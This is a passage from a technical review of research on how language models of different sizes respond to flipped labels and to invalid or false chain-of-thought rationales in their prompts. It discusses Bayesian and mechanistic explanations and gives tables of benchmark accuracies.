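Context windows, the amounts of text that models can take in at once, have grown since 2023, so researchers can now use far more demonstrations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested flipped labels on financial news. *Semantic Anchors* cites the result as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of demonstrations, while Liu cites it as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases. Both could be true if the outcome depends on the model, but neither summary gives figures by model size.

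*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) studies mainly models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and includes the same financial-news task. In most of its experiments, the demonstrations answer yes-or-no questions as a persona, such as a psychopath, would. The model needed substantially more demonstrations to flip its sentiment labels than to take on a persona.

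More demonstrations may not be enough to teach a model reversed labels on every task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task of deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. According to the paper, learning from the prompt alone "struggles severely" on this task, and further training of the model's parameters worked much better. This result covers one task and one method, and does not compare model sizes.

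### Threshold or gradual rise?

A model's answers can change abruptly even if the weight it gives to each demonstration rises smoothly with size. The formula in *Belief Dynamics* makes this easier to see. Let c be the hypothesis that the labels are flipped, c′ the hypothesis that they have their usual meanings, and N the number of demonstrations X, all of them flipped. Then

log [P(c | X) / P(c′ | X)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + γN^(1−α)

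The left side measures how strongly the model favours the flipped meanings after reading the demonstrations. The first term on the right is its prior, which is negative because it initially favours the usual meanings. The last term is the evidence from the demonstrations. The number γ sets how much weight they get, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each additional demonstration count for less. The model switches when the two terms on the right cancel out, which happens at

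N\* = (−log [P(c) / P(c′)] / γ)^(1/(1−α))

As an invented example, suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the flipped meanings, α is 0.5, and the prompt has 16 demonstrations. A model then gives the flipped meanings a probability of 7% if γ is 0.5, 36% if γ is 1, and 97% if γ is 2. Of three models with these values of γ, only the third would usually follow the flipped labels, so a smooth increase in γ could look like a new ability. With 100 demonstrations, the model whose γ is 1 would follow them too.

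The formula predicted behaviour on the flipped financial-news task well, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. This supports the smooth account of demonstrations but does not show an effect of size. The best evidence on size comes from the persona tasks, where Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters began to match a persona after only a few demonstrations and smaller models often needed more. The paper does not test whether larger models also need fewer demonstrations to switch to flipped labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the question inside Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by separating the influence of the demonstrations from the influence of the label's meaning.

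| Test | Sizes (parameters) | Demonstrations per prompt | Threshold, gradual rise or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 to 70 billion | 16 | An effect of size, compatible with either |
| Kossen and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | None to the maximum | Against a threshold above 7 billion; no consistent rise |
| *Semantic Anchors* | 1 to 12 billion | 1 to 8 | Neither |
| Wang, Tse and Zhu | 1 to 1.5 billion | 4 to 32 | Neither, though against a high threshold on every task |
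| Liu | 0.8 to 8 billion | 8, all with one label | Neither |
| *Belief Dynamics* | 7 to 70 billion | 0 to 128 | A gradual rise, but only for personas |

These results fit a gradual rise better than a single threshold. When a model starts to follow flipped labels seems to depend on the task, the number of demonstrations and the model's tuning, as well as its size. None of these studies ran a decisive test. Such a test would use many closely spaced sizes from one model family, on tasks that even the smallest model can do, and plot how many flipped demonstrations each model needs before it follows them.

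There is also less evidence for the largest models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave flipped film-review labels to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Its reasoning traces were longest when 75% of the labels were wrong and shorter when all of them were, perhaps because a consistent set of wrong labels is easier to interpret than a contradictory one. A test of one model cannot show an effect of size, however. Wei et al.'s finding may well extend to the frontier models of 2026, but there appears to be no published flipped-label classification test of them.

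## Why would a larger model give more weight to the demonstrations?

If larger models follow flipped labels more often than small ones, they give either more weight to the demonstrations or less to the prior. The best measurements so far, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, suggest that both gain weight as models grow, but that the demonstrations gain it faster. Researchers agree less about why this happens.

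### Demonstrations as evidence

The log-odds formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* starts from Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. As before, c is the hypothesis that the labels are flipped, c′ the hypothesis that they have their usual meanings, and X the demonstrations. In logarithms, the rule is a sum:

log [P(c | X) / P(c′ | X)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(X | c) / P(X | c′)]

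The last term measures how much better c explains the demonstrations than c′ does. To calculate it, the researchers assumed that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount for every label it gets wrong. If all N labels are flipped, c gets none wrong and c′ gets N wrong, so the term should grow in proportion to N. Real models gain less from each further demonstration, so the researchers multiplied the term by a discount, N^(−α), which makes it γN^(1−α).

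The discount comes from earlier measurements of language models and is not part of Bayes' rule. For an ideal reasoner, 20 independent demonstrations count twice as much as 10, but with α at 0.5 they count only 1.4 times as much. So even if the formula describes a model's behaviour well, that doesn't show that the model carries out Bayesian inference.

A stronger prior needs more demonstrations to overcome it. Suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that N flipped demonstrations contribute √N. If the prior odds against the flipped meanings are 9 to 1, the sum starts at −log 9, or −2.2, and five demonstrations make it positive. At 99 to 1, the sum starts at −4.6 and takes 22 demonstrations to become positive. At 999 to 1, it takes 48.

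A direct test would change a model's prior and nothing else. The researchers approximated this with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. They built each vector by averaging the activations under two contrasting conditions and subtracting one average from the other. In their account, steering with strength m adds a·m to the log odds, as a change in the prior would. Steering towards the target behaviour should then reduce the number of demonstrations the model needs, and it did. On the tasks where a model learns to answer as a persona, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.97.

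The correlation of 0.96 for flipped financial-news labels covers many combinations of steering strength and number of demonstrations. The researchers held out some steering strengths when fitting the formula, but they fitted its four constants to the same task and model. Many S-shaped curves would also correlate well with probabilities that run from near 0 to near 1. The result is good evidence that the prior and the demonstrations roughly add up in log odds, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a model of another size.

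Size could enter the formula through a weaker prior, a larger γ or a smaller α, and *Belief Dynamics* doesn't settle which. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, do propose an answer. In their model, training leaves a language model in the same position as if it had already seen the usual label u times and the flipped label v times. After n flipped demonstrations, the probability of the flipped label is

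(v + n) / (u + v + n)

The sum u + v is the "prior sample size", and the smaller it is, the more each demonstration changes the probabilities. With u = 3 and v = 0.1, the usual label starts with a probability of 97% and still has 49% after three flipped demonstrations. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.01, it also starts at 97% but falls to 23% after one flipped demonstration and 9% after three. Dalal and Misra suggest that larger models have a smaller prior sample size for any two labels because they spread what they learn over many more labels and parameters.

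This is an intuition, and Dalal and Misra chose the numbers to illustrate it. They did not estimate the prior sample size in models of different sizes. Their experiments displayed a Llama 3 model's word probabilities as it learned to translate questions about cricket into a query language. One could just as well argue that a larger model should be less influenced by the demonstrations, because it was trained on more text in which "positive" means positive. Dalal and Misra also claim that their results apply to chain-of-thought prompting because it is a type of in-context learning. But their worked model only counts labels, so it gives no reason to expect that a larger model would copy an invalid rationale.

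### Noise and hidden features

Shi and colleagues propose that larger models take in more features of the input, including irrelevant ones, and are therefore easier to distract. They derived this mathematically for two kinds of very simple model.

In the first, each demonstration is a list of numbers labeled with a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations. The model is a single simplified attention layer, and its size, r, is the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. Shi and colleagues proved that the best model of size r uses only the r directions along which the inputs vary most. They liken these directions to informative words such as "positive" and "negative", and the others to words such as "even" and "just".

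They then added random noise with variance σ² to the labels in the demonstrations. Suppose a small model of size r already covers every direction that matters for the task. A larger model, of size r′, then has a higher squared error, by approximately

(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M

where M is the number of demonstrations and S is the variance of the labels before the noise. For example, let r be 2, r′ be 10, M be 16 and S be 1. The larger model's additional error is 0.5 without label noise and 1.0 when σ² is also 1. Every additional direction lets in some noise and, in this case, nothing useful. If the task did depend on those directions, the larger model could do better.

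The second kind of model learns from labels that depend on whether two hidden features agree. Its size is the number of attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to the current one. With eight features, two of them important, the best small model has four heads and the best large one has eight. The small model covers only the important features and takes in half as much noise as the large one, measured by the noise's average squared size.

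Shi and colleagues also looked for this difference in real models. They added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured how strongly attention linked the labels to each part. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, attention went mainly to the review, while in the 70-billion-parameter version it went to both the review and the added sentence. This fits the theory, although attention to a sentence does not show that the sentence affected the answer.

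The main difficulty is that a prompt in which every label is flipped describes a different task perfectly, so the flipped labels are not noise. The weighted-sum setting has no prior about the direction of the labels. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstration labels, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction exactly, whatever the model's size. The setting with hidden features does have a prior, but a complete flip can't shift it. The heads of the best model come in opposing pairs, so reversing every label leaves the output unchanged, again at every size. Neither setting reproduces the pattern in which small models keep to their prior and large models reverse their answers.

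The theory fits better when at most half of the labels are flipped. Up to that point, each additional flip makes the demonstrations more contradictory, and the theory predicts that performance will drop more in larger models.

### Measuring the two influences separately

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* measures most directly how the balance changes with size. It uses four sizes of Qwen3 base model and 12 demonstrations per prompt. The sentences fall into two classes, such as animals and food, or English and Spanish.

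When the demonstrations carry the ordinary labels "animal" and "food" and the new sentence is about an animal, the researchers define the margin as the log probability of "animal" minus that of "food". They measure it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A margin of 1 nat means that the model gives "animal" about 2.7 times the probability of "food", and 2 nats means about seven times.

Next they exchanged the two words throughout the demonstrations, so that the right answer by the prompt's own rule became "food". This time they subtracted the log probability of "animal" from that of "food". In the ordinary prompt, the demonstrations and the word's meaning support the same answer. In the flipped prompt they oppose each other. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the words' meaning, then

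ordinary margin = R + P
flipped margin = R − P

R is half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. For the largest model, the margins were 6.74 and 1.05, so R is (6.74 + 1.05) / 2, or 3.90, and P is (6.74 − 1.05) / 2, or 2.85.

| Parameters | Ordinary margin (nats) | Flipped margin (nats) | R | P | P/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
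| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

In the smallest model the two parts almost cancel out, so flipped demonstrations leave the two labels about equally probable. In the largest, a margin of 1.05 nats makes the flipped label about 2.9 times as probable as the other. The influence of meaning, P, grew with size to 2.6 times its starting value, but R grew more, to 3.6 times.

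This counts against the simple form of Dalal and Misra's explanation. If the starting odds stay the same, a smaller prior sample size lowers P, but the measured P rose. Their explanation could still be right if larger models also start with more lopsided odds, but then model size would have two opposing effects on P.

The measurements fit more easily with *Belief Dynamics*. If the prior and the demonstrations add up in log odds, and correct and flipped demonstrations carry equal weight, then P is the strength of the prior and R is the evidence term, γN^(1−α). With an illustrative α of 0.5, the smallest Qwen3 model would need 13 flipped demonstrations before it favoured the flipped label, and the largest would need seven, despite its stronger prior.

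The ratio P/R is more informative than the flipped margin alone, because a model can become more confident about everything without changing which influence is stronger. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning raised R from 2.87 to 7.30 and P from 2.52 to 6.75. The flipped margin rose from 0.35 to 0.55, a change in favour of the demonstrations, but P/R rose from 0.88 to 0.92, slightly in favour of meaning. Wei and colleagues had concluded that instruction tuning strengthens the prior more than the ability to learn from the prompt, but in this model it strengthened both by similar amounts.

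The researchers also searched for the attention heads responsible. They removed heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average over similar prompts, and recorded how the margin changed. Some heads, which they call readers, find earlier sentences of the same class as the new one and copy the labels that followed, so removing a reader lowers the margin. Other heads, called brakes, reduce the margin. Some of these specifically reduce the influence of meaning, so removing them raises P.

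All four models had both kinds of head. The summed effect of the readers grew from 2.1 nats in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest, and that of the brakes on meaning grew from 1.7 to 4.0. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* singles out the brakes' total as rising in step with the flipped margin, but the readers' total also rises at every size, and four models are too few to show which matters more. Some of the growth may be because the search covered 640 heads in each of the two larger models and only 288 in each of the two smaller ones. Each total also adds up the effects of removing heads one at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of removing them all together.

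The researchers recorded their predictions beforehand and reported which ones failed. For example, they had expected the 1.7-billion-parameter model to have a negative flipped margin, but it was 0.14, with an interval that included zero. The trend in P/R is steady, but it comes from one model family, two-class tasks and models no larger than 8 billion parameters. We don't know whether it continues at the sizes where Wei and colleagues saw the largest effects.

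### Where false demonstrations take effect

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) had already reported signs of similar copying in older models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer to show which label the model would favour if processing stopped there. They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations.

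In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations were right or wrong. The two then diverged sharply at what the paper calls a critical layer, which fell between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. After that layer, accuracy with wrong demonstrations declined. With every label wrong, GPT-J averaged 37.4%, but it averaged 47.7% when the researchers disabled everything after layer 16. Disabling only the attention heads in those later layers worked almost as well, at 47.6%, while disabling only the other main components, the feed-forward layers, gave 38.0%. The attention heads therefore caused most of the drop in accuracy.

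Halawi and colleagues traced part of this effect to five attention heads, which they identified on a toy task. When the demonstrations labelled tomatoes, garlic and kale as "sport" and the next item was "beet", these heads attended to the earlier "sport" labels and made that answer more probable. Removing the five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong demonstrations, averaged over the 14 real datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the demonstrations were right.

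The paper calls them "false induction heads", but they behave much like the readers in Qwen3, which copy whichever label follows a sentence of the right class. Such a head need not distinguish true labels from false ones. Removing it probably lowers accuracy only slightly when the labels are correct, because the model's prior gives the same answer.

The results also suggest that smaller models copy labels in their late layers too. Halawi and colleagues report that the benefit of stopping early did not appear to depend on model size. When every label was wrong, disabling the late layers raised average accuracy by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), 10.3 in GPT-J (6 billion) and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though the last gain is within the margin of error. If small models already have the mechanism for copying labels, size probably changes how strongly it acts relative to the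 prior.

The two studies do not fully agree about where in the model the prior enters. On film reviews with flipped labels, Halawi and colleagues could recover better-than-chance answers from the middle of the model when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B". This suggests that the meaning of the labels had already influenced the answer by the middle layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that the prior enters in the late layers. The studies used different models and methods, so both descriptions could be right.

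### What would tell the explanations apart

Random labels offer one useful test. In the formula from *Belief Dynamics*, a prompt with half its labels flipped supports both hypotheses equally, so the prior decides. GPT-J's results roughly fit this. With 40 demonstrations, random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points compared with correct labels, and fully flipped labels lowered it by 28, nearly twice as much. Shi and colleagues predict that random labels will harm larger models more, and that the difference will shrink as demonstrations accumulate because the noise averages out. Testing both random and fully flipped labels at several model sizes and prompt lengths would show whether sensitivity to noise and the tendency to reverse an answer increase together.

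Measuring R and P with different numbers of demonstrations would distinguish the two Bayesian accounts. If the prior and the evidence add together, P should stay constant while R grows. In Dalal and Misra's model, P should shrink as the prompt gets longer. The same measurements would show whether larger models gain more from each early demonstration (a larger γ) or whether their gain per demonstration falls more slowly as demonstrations accumulate (a smaller α).

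The claim about brakes should be tested with an intervention. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researchers found 74 heads that restrain the influence of meaning. If these brakes explain why the model follows flipped labels, removing all of them at once should bring the flipped margin back to around zero or below, as in the smallest model. If removing them does not have that effect but weakening the readers does, the growth of R is the better explanation.

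## Do models copy faulty reasoning from the demonstrations?

A flipped label is a single wrong word, but a rationale can contain a wrong sum, have correct sums but never reach the answer, or drift into a different problem. In 2022 and 2023, several groups put faults like these into demonstrations. Models mostly still reasoned soundly when the logic in the prompt was bad, but they copied some other faults. In one experiment, a model did worse with false arithmetic in the rationales than with no rationales.

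### Steps that do not lead to the answer

Wang and colleagues divided each rationale into "bridging objects", which the model has to pass through to reach the answer, and "language templates", which are the words around them. The bridging objects are the numbers and equations in an arithmetic rationale, or the names in a factual one. In Leah's problem, 32 + 42 = 74 is a bridging object, and "So in total they had" is part of a template.

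They then rewrote by hand all eight rationales in a prompt for GSM8K and all four in a prompt for Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-step factual questions. They kept the opening facts, which only repeat the question, and replaced everything after them with steps that don't lead to the answer. One demonstration asks how many trees workers planted in a grove that had 15 trees before the planting and 21 afterwards. The invalid rationale adds 15 and 21 to get 36, claims that there were 6 workers, and divides 36 by 6 to get 6, which is the right answer. A factual demonstration asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a king of Gorkha. Its invalid rationale goes from the king to his kingdom, then to the prince who established it, then to a child of that prince, and ends on the right name.

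Some of the rewritten demonstrations end with wrong answers. One of the eight for GSM8K concludes that a man has 37 golf balls when he should have 33. Two of the four for Bamboogle also end with wrong answers, so the Bamboogle test mixes invalid reasoning with wrong answers.

The main model was text-davinci-002, which had followed flipped labels in Wei et al.'s experiments. The table shows the percent accuracy of this model and three others on GSM8K.

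| Model | No rationales | Sound rationales | Invalid rationales | Share of the sound score kept | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 81% | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 94% | 92% |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 86% | 76% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% | 101% |

Wang and colleagues report that invalid rationales achieve over 80–90% of normal performance. For text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, accuracy is 39.5% with invalid rationales and 48.5% with valid ones, a ratio of 81%. But the model solves 15.4% of the problems with no rationales, so the invalid ones keep only (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4), or 73%, of the improvement. On Bamboogle the two figures are 87% and 76%. On both benchmarks, invalid rationales lose about a quarter of the benefit, which is more than the 80–90% figure suggests but still surprisingly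 little for rationales that make no sense.

The traces suggest that text-davinci-002 did not adopt the bad logic. When it answered correctly after seeing invalid rationales, its steps were almost always valid, and its traces looked much like those it wrote after sound rationales. It also made similar mistakes with both prompts. Wang and colleagues examined 20 problems that the model solved only with the sound rationales and 20 that it solved only with the invalid ones. In each group, 20% of the errors were calculation errors, and the rest were missing steps or misunderstandings of the problem.

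From this they conclude that the two prompts are unlikely to differ systematically, which goes too far. The model solved 196 problems with only one of the prompts, and for 134 of them that was the prompt with sound rationales. If the prompts were equally good, we would expect about 98, with a standard deviation of 7. The actual count is about five standard deviations higher, so the invalid rationales did reduce the model's accuracy somewhat, even though they didn't teach it to reason badly.

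The demonstrations probably could not have taught the model faulty reasoning, because the eight invalid rationales share no common error that it could apply to a new problem. Most also depend on their author already knowing the answer. For example, the rationale for Leah's problem subtracts an unexplained 6 from 45 only because the answer has to be 39. To imitate this on a new problem, a model would have to choose an answer first and then invent arithmetic to reach it. It would then presumably score about as well as it does with no rationales, which is 15%.

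### Irrelevant and disordered rationales

Since valid logic seemed to matter so little, Wang and colleagues looked for properties of a rationale that mattered more. They tested relevance, meaning that a rationale uses the numbers and subject matter of its own question, and coherence, meaning that its steps come in a workable order. They started from the sound rationales so that each edit damaged only one property.

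They made the numbers irrelevant by replacing Leah's 32, 42 and 35 with 19, 31 and 29 and adjusting the sums to match. They made the words irrelevant by borrowing the wording of another solution, so the rationale for the question about Leah's chocolates was about a woman called Patricia growing her hair. They destroyed coherence by shuffling the numbers, the words or both.

| Rationales in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | Flan-PaLM |
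|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 65.8 |
| Irrelevant words | 32.8 | 64.9 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 64.6 |
| Words out of order | 25.8 | 63.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 64.2 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 64.5 |
| None | 15.4 | 21.8 |

Each of these edits lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy more than invalid logic did. When both the words and the numbers were irrelevant, its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 11.0%, lower than with no rationales. Of the 20 traces Wang and colleagues read from that test, 15 were off topic. Many were about cats and dogs, or passengers and buses, which they suspect are common subjects in the model's mathematical training text. When the words were out of order, 14 of the 20 traces they read were incoherent too.

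Text-davinci-002 copied the rationales' irrelevance and disorder, but not their faulty logic. One likely reason is that the first two faults are easy to generalise. If all eight rationales are irrelevant to their questions, a model can write another irrelevant one without working out anything about the arithmetic.

Wrong answers may account for part of the damage. All eight demonstrations with irrelevant numbers end in a wrong answer (Leah is left with 21 chocolates instead of 39), and a model that copied them by making up its own numbers could hardly get a problem right. Wrong answers can't explain the effect of disordered words, because those rationales still end in the right answers. The ranking of the edits varied between tasks. On Bamboogle, irrelevant words did more harm than irrelevant names, but on GSM8K, irrelevant numbers did more harm than irrelevant words.

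Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found a similar effect a few months earlier in *Text and Patterns*. They worked mainly with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems without rationales and 27.4% with them. When they changed the people and objects in the rationales but not in the questions, so that a question about Shawn's toys had a rationale about Teddy's cookies, accuracy fell to 16.6%. The model often made the same kind of substitution in its own rationales, such as writing about sweaters when the question was about apples.

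None of the edits made any real difference to Flan-PaLM's scores, even when the rationales had nothing to do with the questions. Google had trained it on arithmetic and factual questions with the reasoning written out, so it could already answer them and apparently relied very little on the rationales. PaLM, which lacked that training, fell to 16.4% when both words and numbers were irrelevant, and text-davinci-003 fell to 16.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that these edits do less harm to models with more prior knowledge of the task. That fits Flan-PaLM, but text-davinci-003 was very sensitive to irrelevance even though invalid logic barely affected it, so being able to do arithmetic evidently doesn't stop a model from copying the subject matter of the demonstrations.

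### False steps and wrong answers

Every equation in Wang et al.'s eight invalid GSM8K rationales is true. The rationales are invalid because equations such as 42 − 32 = 10 and 10 + 35 = 45 don't help answer the question. Other researchers instead made the individual steps false.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put errors in the demonstrations, such as the equation 5 + 3 = 7 or the date 2/6/2022 for two days after 2/2/2022. These errors had little effect on the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Its accuracy fell from 27.4% to 24.4% on GSM8K and from 45.2% to 44.8% on questions about dates, and it rose from 60.6% to 64.8% on sorting numbers. Deleting the equations lowered GSM8K accuracy more than making them false did, to 21.5%.

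The results were very different on a fourth task, in which the model judged whether a sentence about sports, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line", was plausible. A sound rationale identifies the player's sport and the activity's sport, and the sentence is plausible if they match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the activity's sport with a wrong one, such as soccer instead of basketball, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, well below the model's 71.1% without rationales.

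This task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh take the model's slightly lower score of 46% as a hint that it was actively producing wrong answers, but this is weak evidence. By the calculation used earlier for text-davinci-002, the model would have reversed about 55% of its answers, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Still, the false rationales clearly did more harm than just cancelling the benefit of the sound ones. They also broke the one rule that the task depends on, that the two sports must match, whereas a wrong sum in a word problem leaves the method intact.

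Wang and colleagues objected that most of the altered rationales in *Text and Patterns* were still correct. In one test, for example, Shawn has 5.5 toys instead of 5, but the question changes to match, so 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 is correct reasoning for the new question. The objection is fair for tests of that kind but doesn't apply to 5 + 3 = 7, which is wrong whatever the question. Still, a single false sum is a much smaller fault than a rationale that never gets closer to the answer. In *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023) later kept the main conclusion but stated it cautiously. They think the steps may show a model what the task is without necessarily teaching it how to solve it.

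*Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Ye, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that false steps can mislead a model. In its edited demonstrations, each error carries through to the final answer. Leah's problem becomes 32 + 42 = 62, then 62 − 35 = 27. The paper makes similar edits to a coin-flip task, in which a coin starts heads up, Ka does not flip it, and Sal does. The false rationale says the coin turns tails up when Ka leaves it alone and heads up when Sal flips it, so the answer to "Is the coin still heads up?" changes from "no" to "yes". The table shows accuracy in percent.

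| Model | GSM8K, no rationales | GSM8K, sound | GSM8K, false | Coin flips, no rationales | Coin flips, sound | Coin flips, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 5.5 | 32.5 | 18.5 | 51.5 | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 7.5 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 100 | 52.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 26.5 | 57.5 | 16.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |

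With Ye et al.'s demonstrations, text-davinci-002 fell from 57.5% to 16.5% on GSM8K, ten points below its score with no rationales. The same model had kept most of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K with Wang et al.'s invalid rationales. Ye et al.'s demonstrations contain false equations and end in wrong answers, and either or both of these differences could explain the drop. A model that copied them would get its own sums wrong, while one that copied Wang et al.'s would still write true equations. PaLM's accuracy barely changed when demonstrations contained false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7, which suggests that false equations alone may not cause the drop, but PaLM was a different and probably weaker model. An experiment that varies the equations and the final answers separately in one model is needed to settle this.

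The accuracy figures also can't show how the model went wrong. It might have written false sums itself, or the contradictory prompt might have disrupted its reasoning in some other way. Blanking out intermediate results, as in "32+42=_", lowered accuracy less than falsifying them. In Ye and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-002 scored between 27.5% and 29.5% with the blanks, about the same as with no rationales. So the false numbers lowered accuracy by more than the loss of worked steps can explain.

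On GSM8K, the two models without instruction tuning, OPT and the original GPT-3, kept about half of the benefit, while both tuned models did worse than they had with no rationales. The easier tasks do not support a link between this result and text-davinci-002's readiness to follow flipped labels. On coin flips, text-davinci-002 ignored the false rationales and got every question right. In another task, the model has to join the last letters of two words. The false demonstration gives "y" as the last letter of "Bill" and "e" as the last letter of "Gates", but the model still scored 99.5%, compared with 16.0% without rationales. It must have benefited from seeing the steps laid out, and then carried out each step correctly.

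Irrelevant rationales again hurt performance on these tasks. When Ye and colleagues gave each question a rationale from another question, text-davinci-002 fell to 13.0% on the letter task and 69.0% on the coin task. On GSM8K, however, it scored 34.5% with swapped rationales, twice its score with false ones. The claim that relevance matters more than correctness therefore holds only for some tasks and some kinds of error.

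Ye and colleagues conclude that models generally follow the explanations in a prompt, and they contrast this with Min et al.'s finding that labels hardly matter. They also say that partly correct explanations still work better than none, though their own GSM8K results for the two tuned models are exceptions.

A less controlled study also suggests that the kind of error matters. In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023), GPT-3.5 wrote its own five demonstrations before answering each GSM8K problem. Li and colleagues inspected 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and found at least one faulty demonstration before 7 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. In three cases, the model answered correctly even though all five demonstrations were faulty. They found that the harmless faults were often miscalculations, badly posed questions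 or errors in extracting the answer, and less often errors of logic.

This appears to reverse the earlier pattern, in which bad logic did little harm and false sums did a great deal. But researchers didn't insert the errors here. The model wrote its own demonstrations to resemble the problem it was about to solve, so a problem that was too hard for it would tend to produce both bad logic in the demonstrations and a wrong answer. The logical errors may have reflected that difficulty rather than caused the wrong answers.

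### Harder tasks

By 2023, critics were objecting that the evidence came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, responded by testing invalid rationales on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which the best models had not beaten the average human rater when researchers compiled it. The tasks range from evaluating logical expressions to understanding dates.

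Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the rationales in each prompt's three demonstrations to include nonsensical or invalid steps, but kept every final answer correct. One rationale includes the reasoning that "not not True" means "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives. Another includes the reasoning that tomorrow is 11/12/2019, so today is 11/12/2018. They wrote each rationale once and did not adjust it to improve the results. They could afford to test only one model, and chose Codex because it had done best on these tasks in earlier work.

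Averaged over all the tasks, models did almost as well with invalid rationales as with sound ones, and better than with answers only. This answers the objection that earlier studies used too few tasks, and makes it less likely that the results depended on some peculiarity of GSM8K.

However, the average may understate the difference between sound and invalid rationales. Most of Codex's benefit from sound rationales came from the algorithmic tasks. On many of the language tasks, sound rationales helped little or even hurt, so there was little or no benefit for invalid ones to lose. The results also varied widely across tasks, and no kind of prompt was consistently best.

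Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion uses the phrase "completely illogical reasoning", which also overstates how illogical the demonstrations were. The rationale about multiple negatives begins by correctly explaining how to evaluate brackets and in what order to apply "not", "and" and "or", and it ends with the correct step that "not True" is False. A model could learn a good deal from it about how to lay out a solution, and could easily disregard the false claim about English grammar.

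They also found errors in the original prompts, which other researchers had written as examples of good reasoning. The rationales for at least three tasks were affected. One changes −41 to −61 partway through, then gives (−61) × (−3) as 123. The product is 183, but 123 is the right answer to the original problem. The researchers who wrote the prompts confirmed all three errors. Published results with "correct" demonstrations had therefore included some invalid ones, which nobody had noticed from the scores.

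### Comparison with flipped labels

The experiments don't quite support the conclusion that text-davinci-002 follows wrong labels but not wrong reasoning, because the score a model would get by following the demonstrations differs from one experiment to another. The table compares four tests of this model, with accuracy in percent.

| Edit to the demonstrations | Score if the model disregards the edit | Score if it follows the edit | Actual score |
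|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels (Wei and colleagues) | 90.3 | 9.7 | 22.5 |
| Invalid rationales, GSM8K (Wang and colleagues) | 48.5 | About 15 | 39.5 |
| False rationales, GSM8K (Ye and colleagues) | 57.5 | Near 0 | 16.5 |
| False rationales, coin flips (Ye and colleagues) | 100 | Near 0 | 100 |

The model scored as low as 22.5% with flipped labels, which shows that it used them. If the flipped labels had only confused the model, it would have scored about 50%.

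In Wang et al.'s test, by contrast, a model does well by disregarding the fault, so a high score is good evidence that it didn't adopt the bad logic. A low score would have been hard to interpret, because the model might have copied the bad logic or just been confused. The same ambiguity applies to Ye et al.'s result on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, so a confused model will nearly always be wrong.

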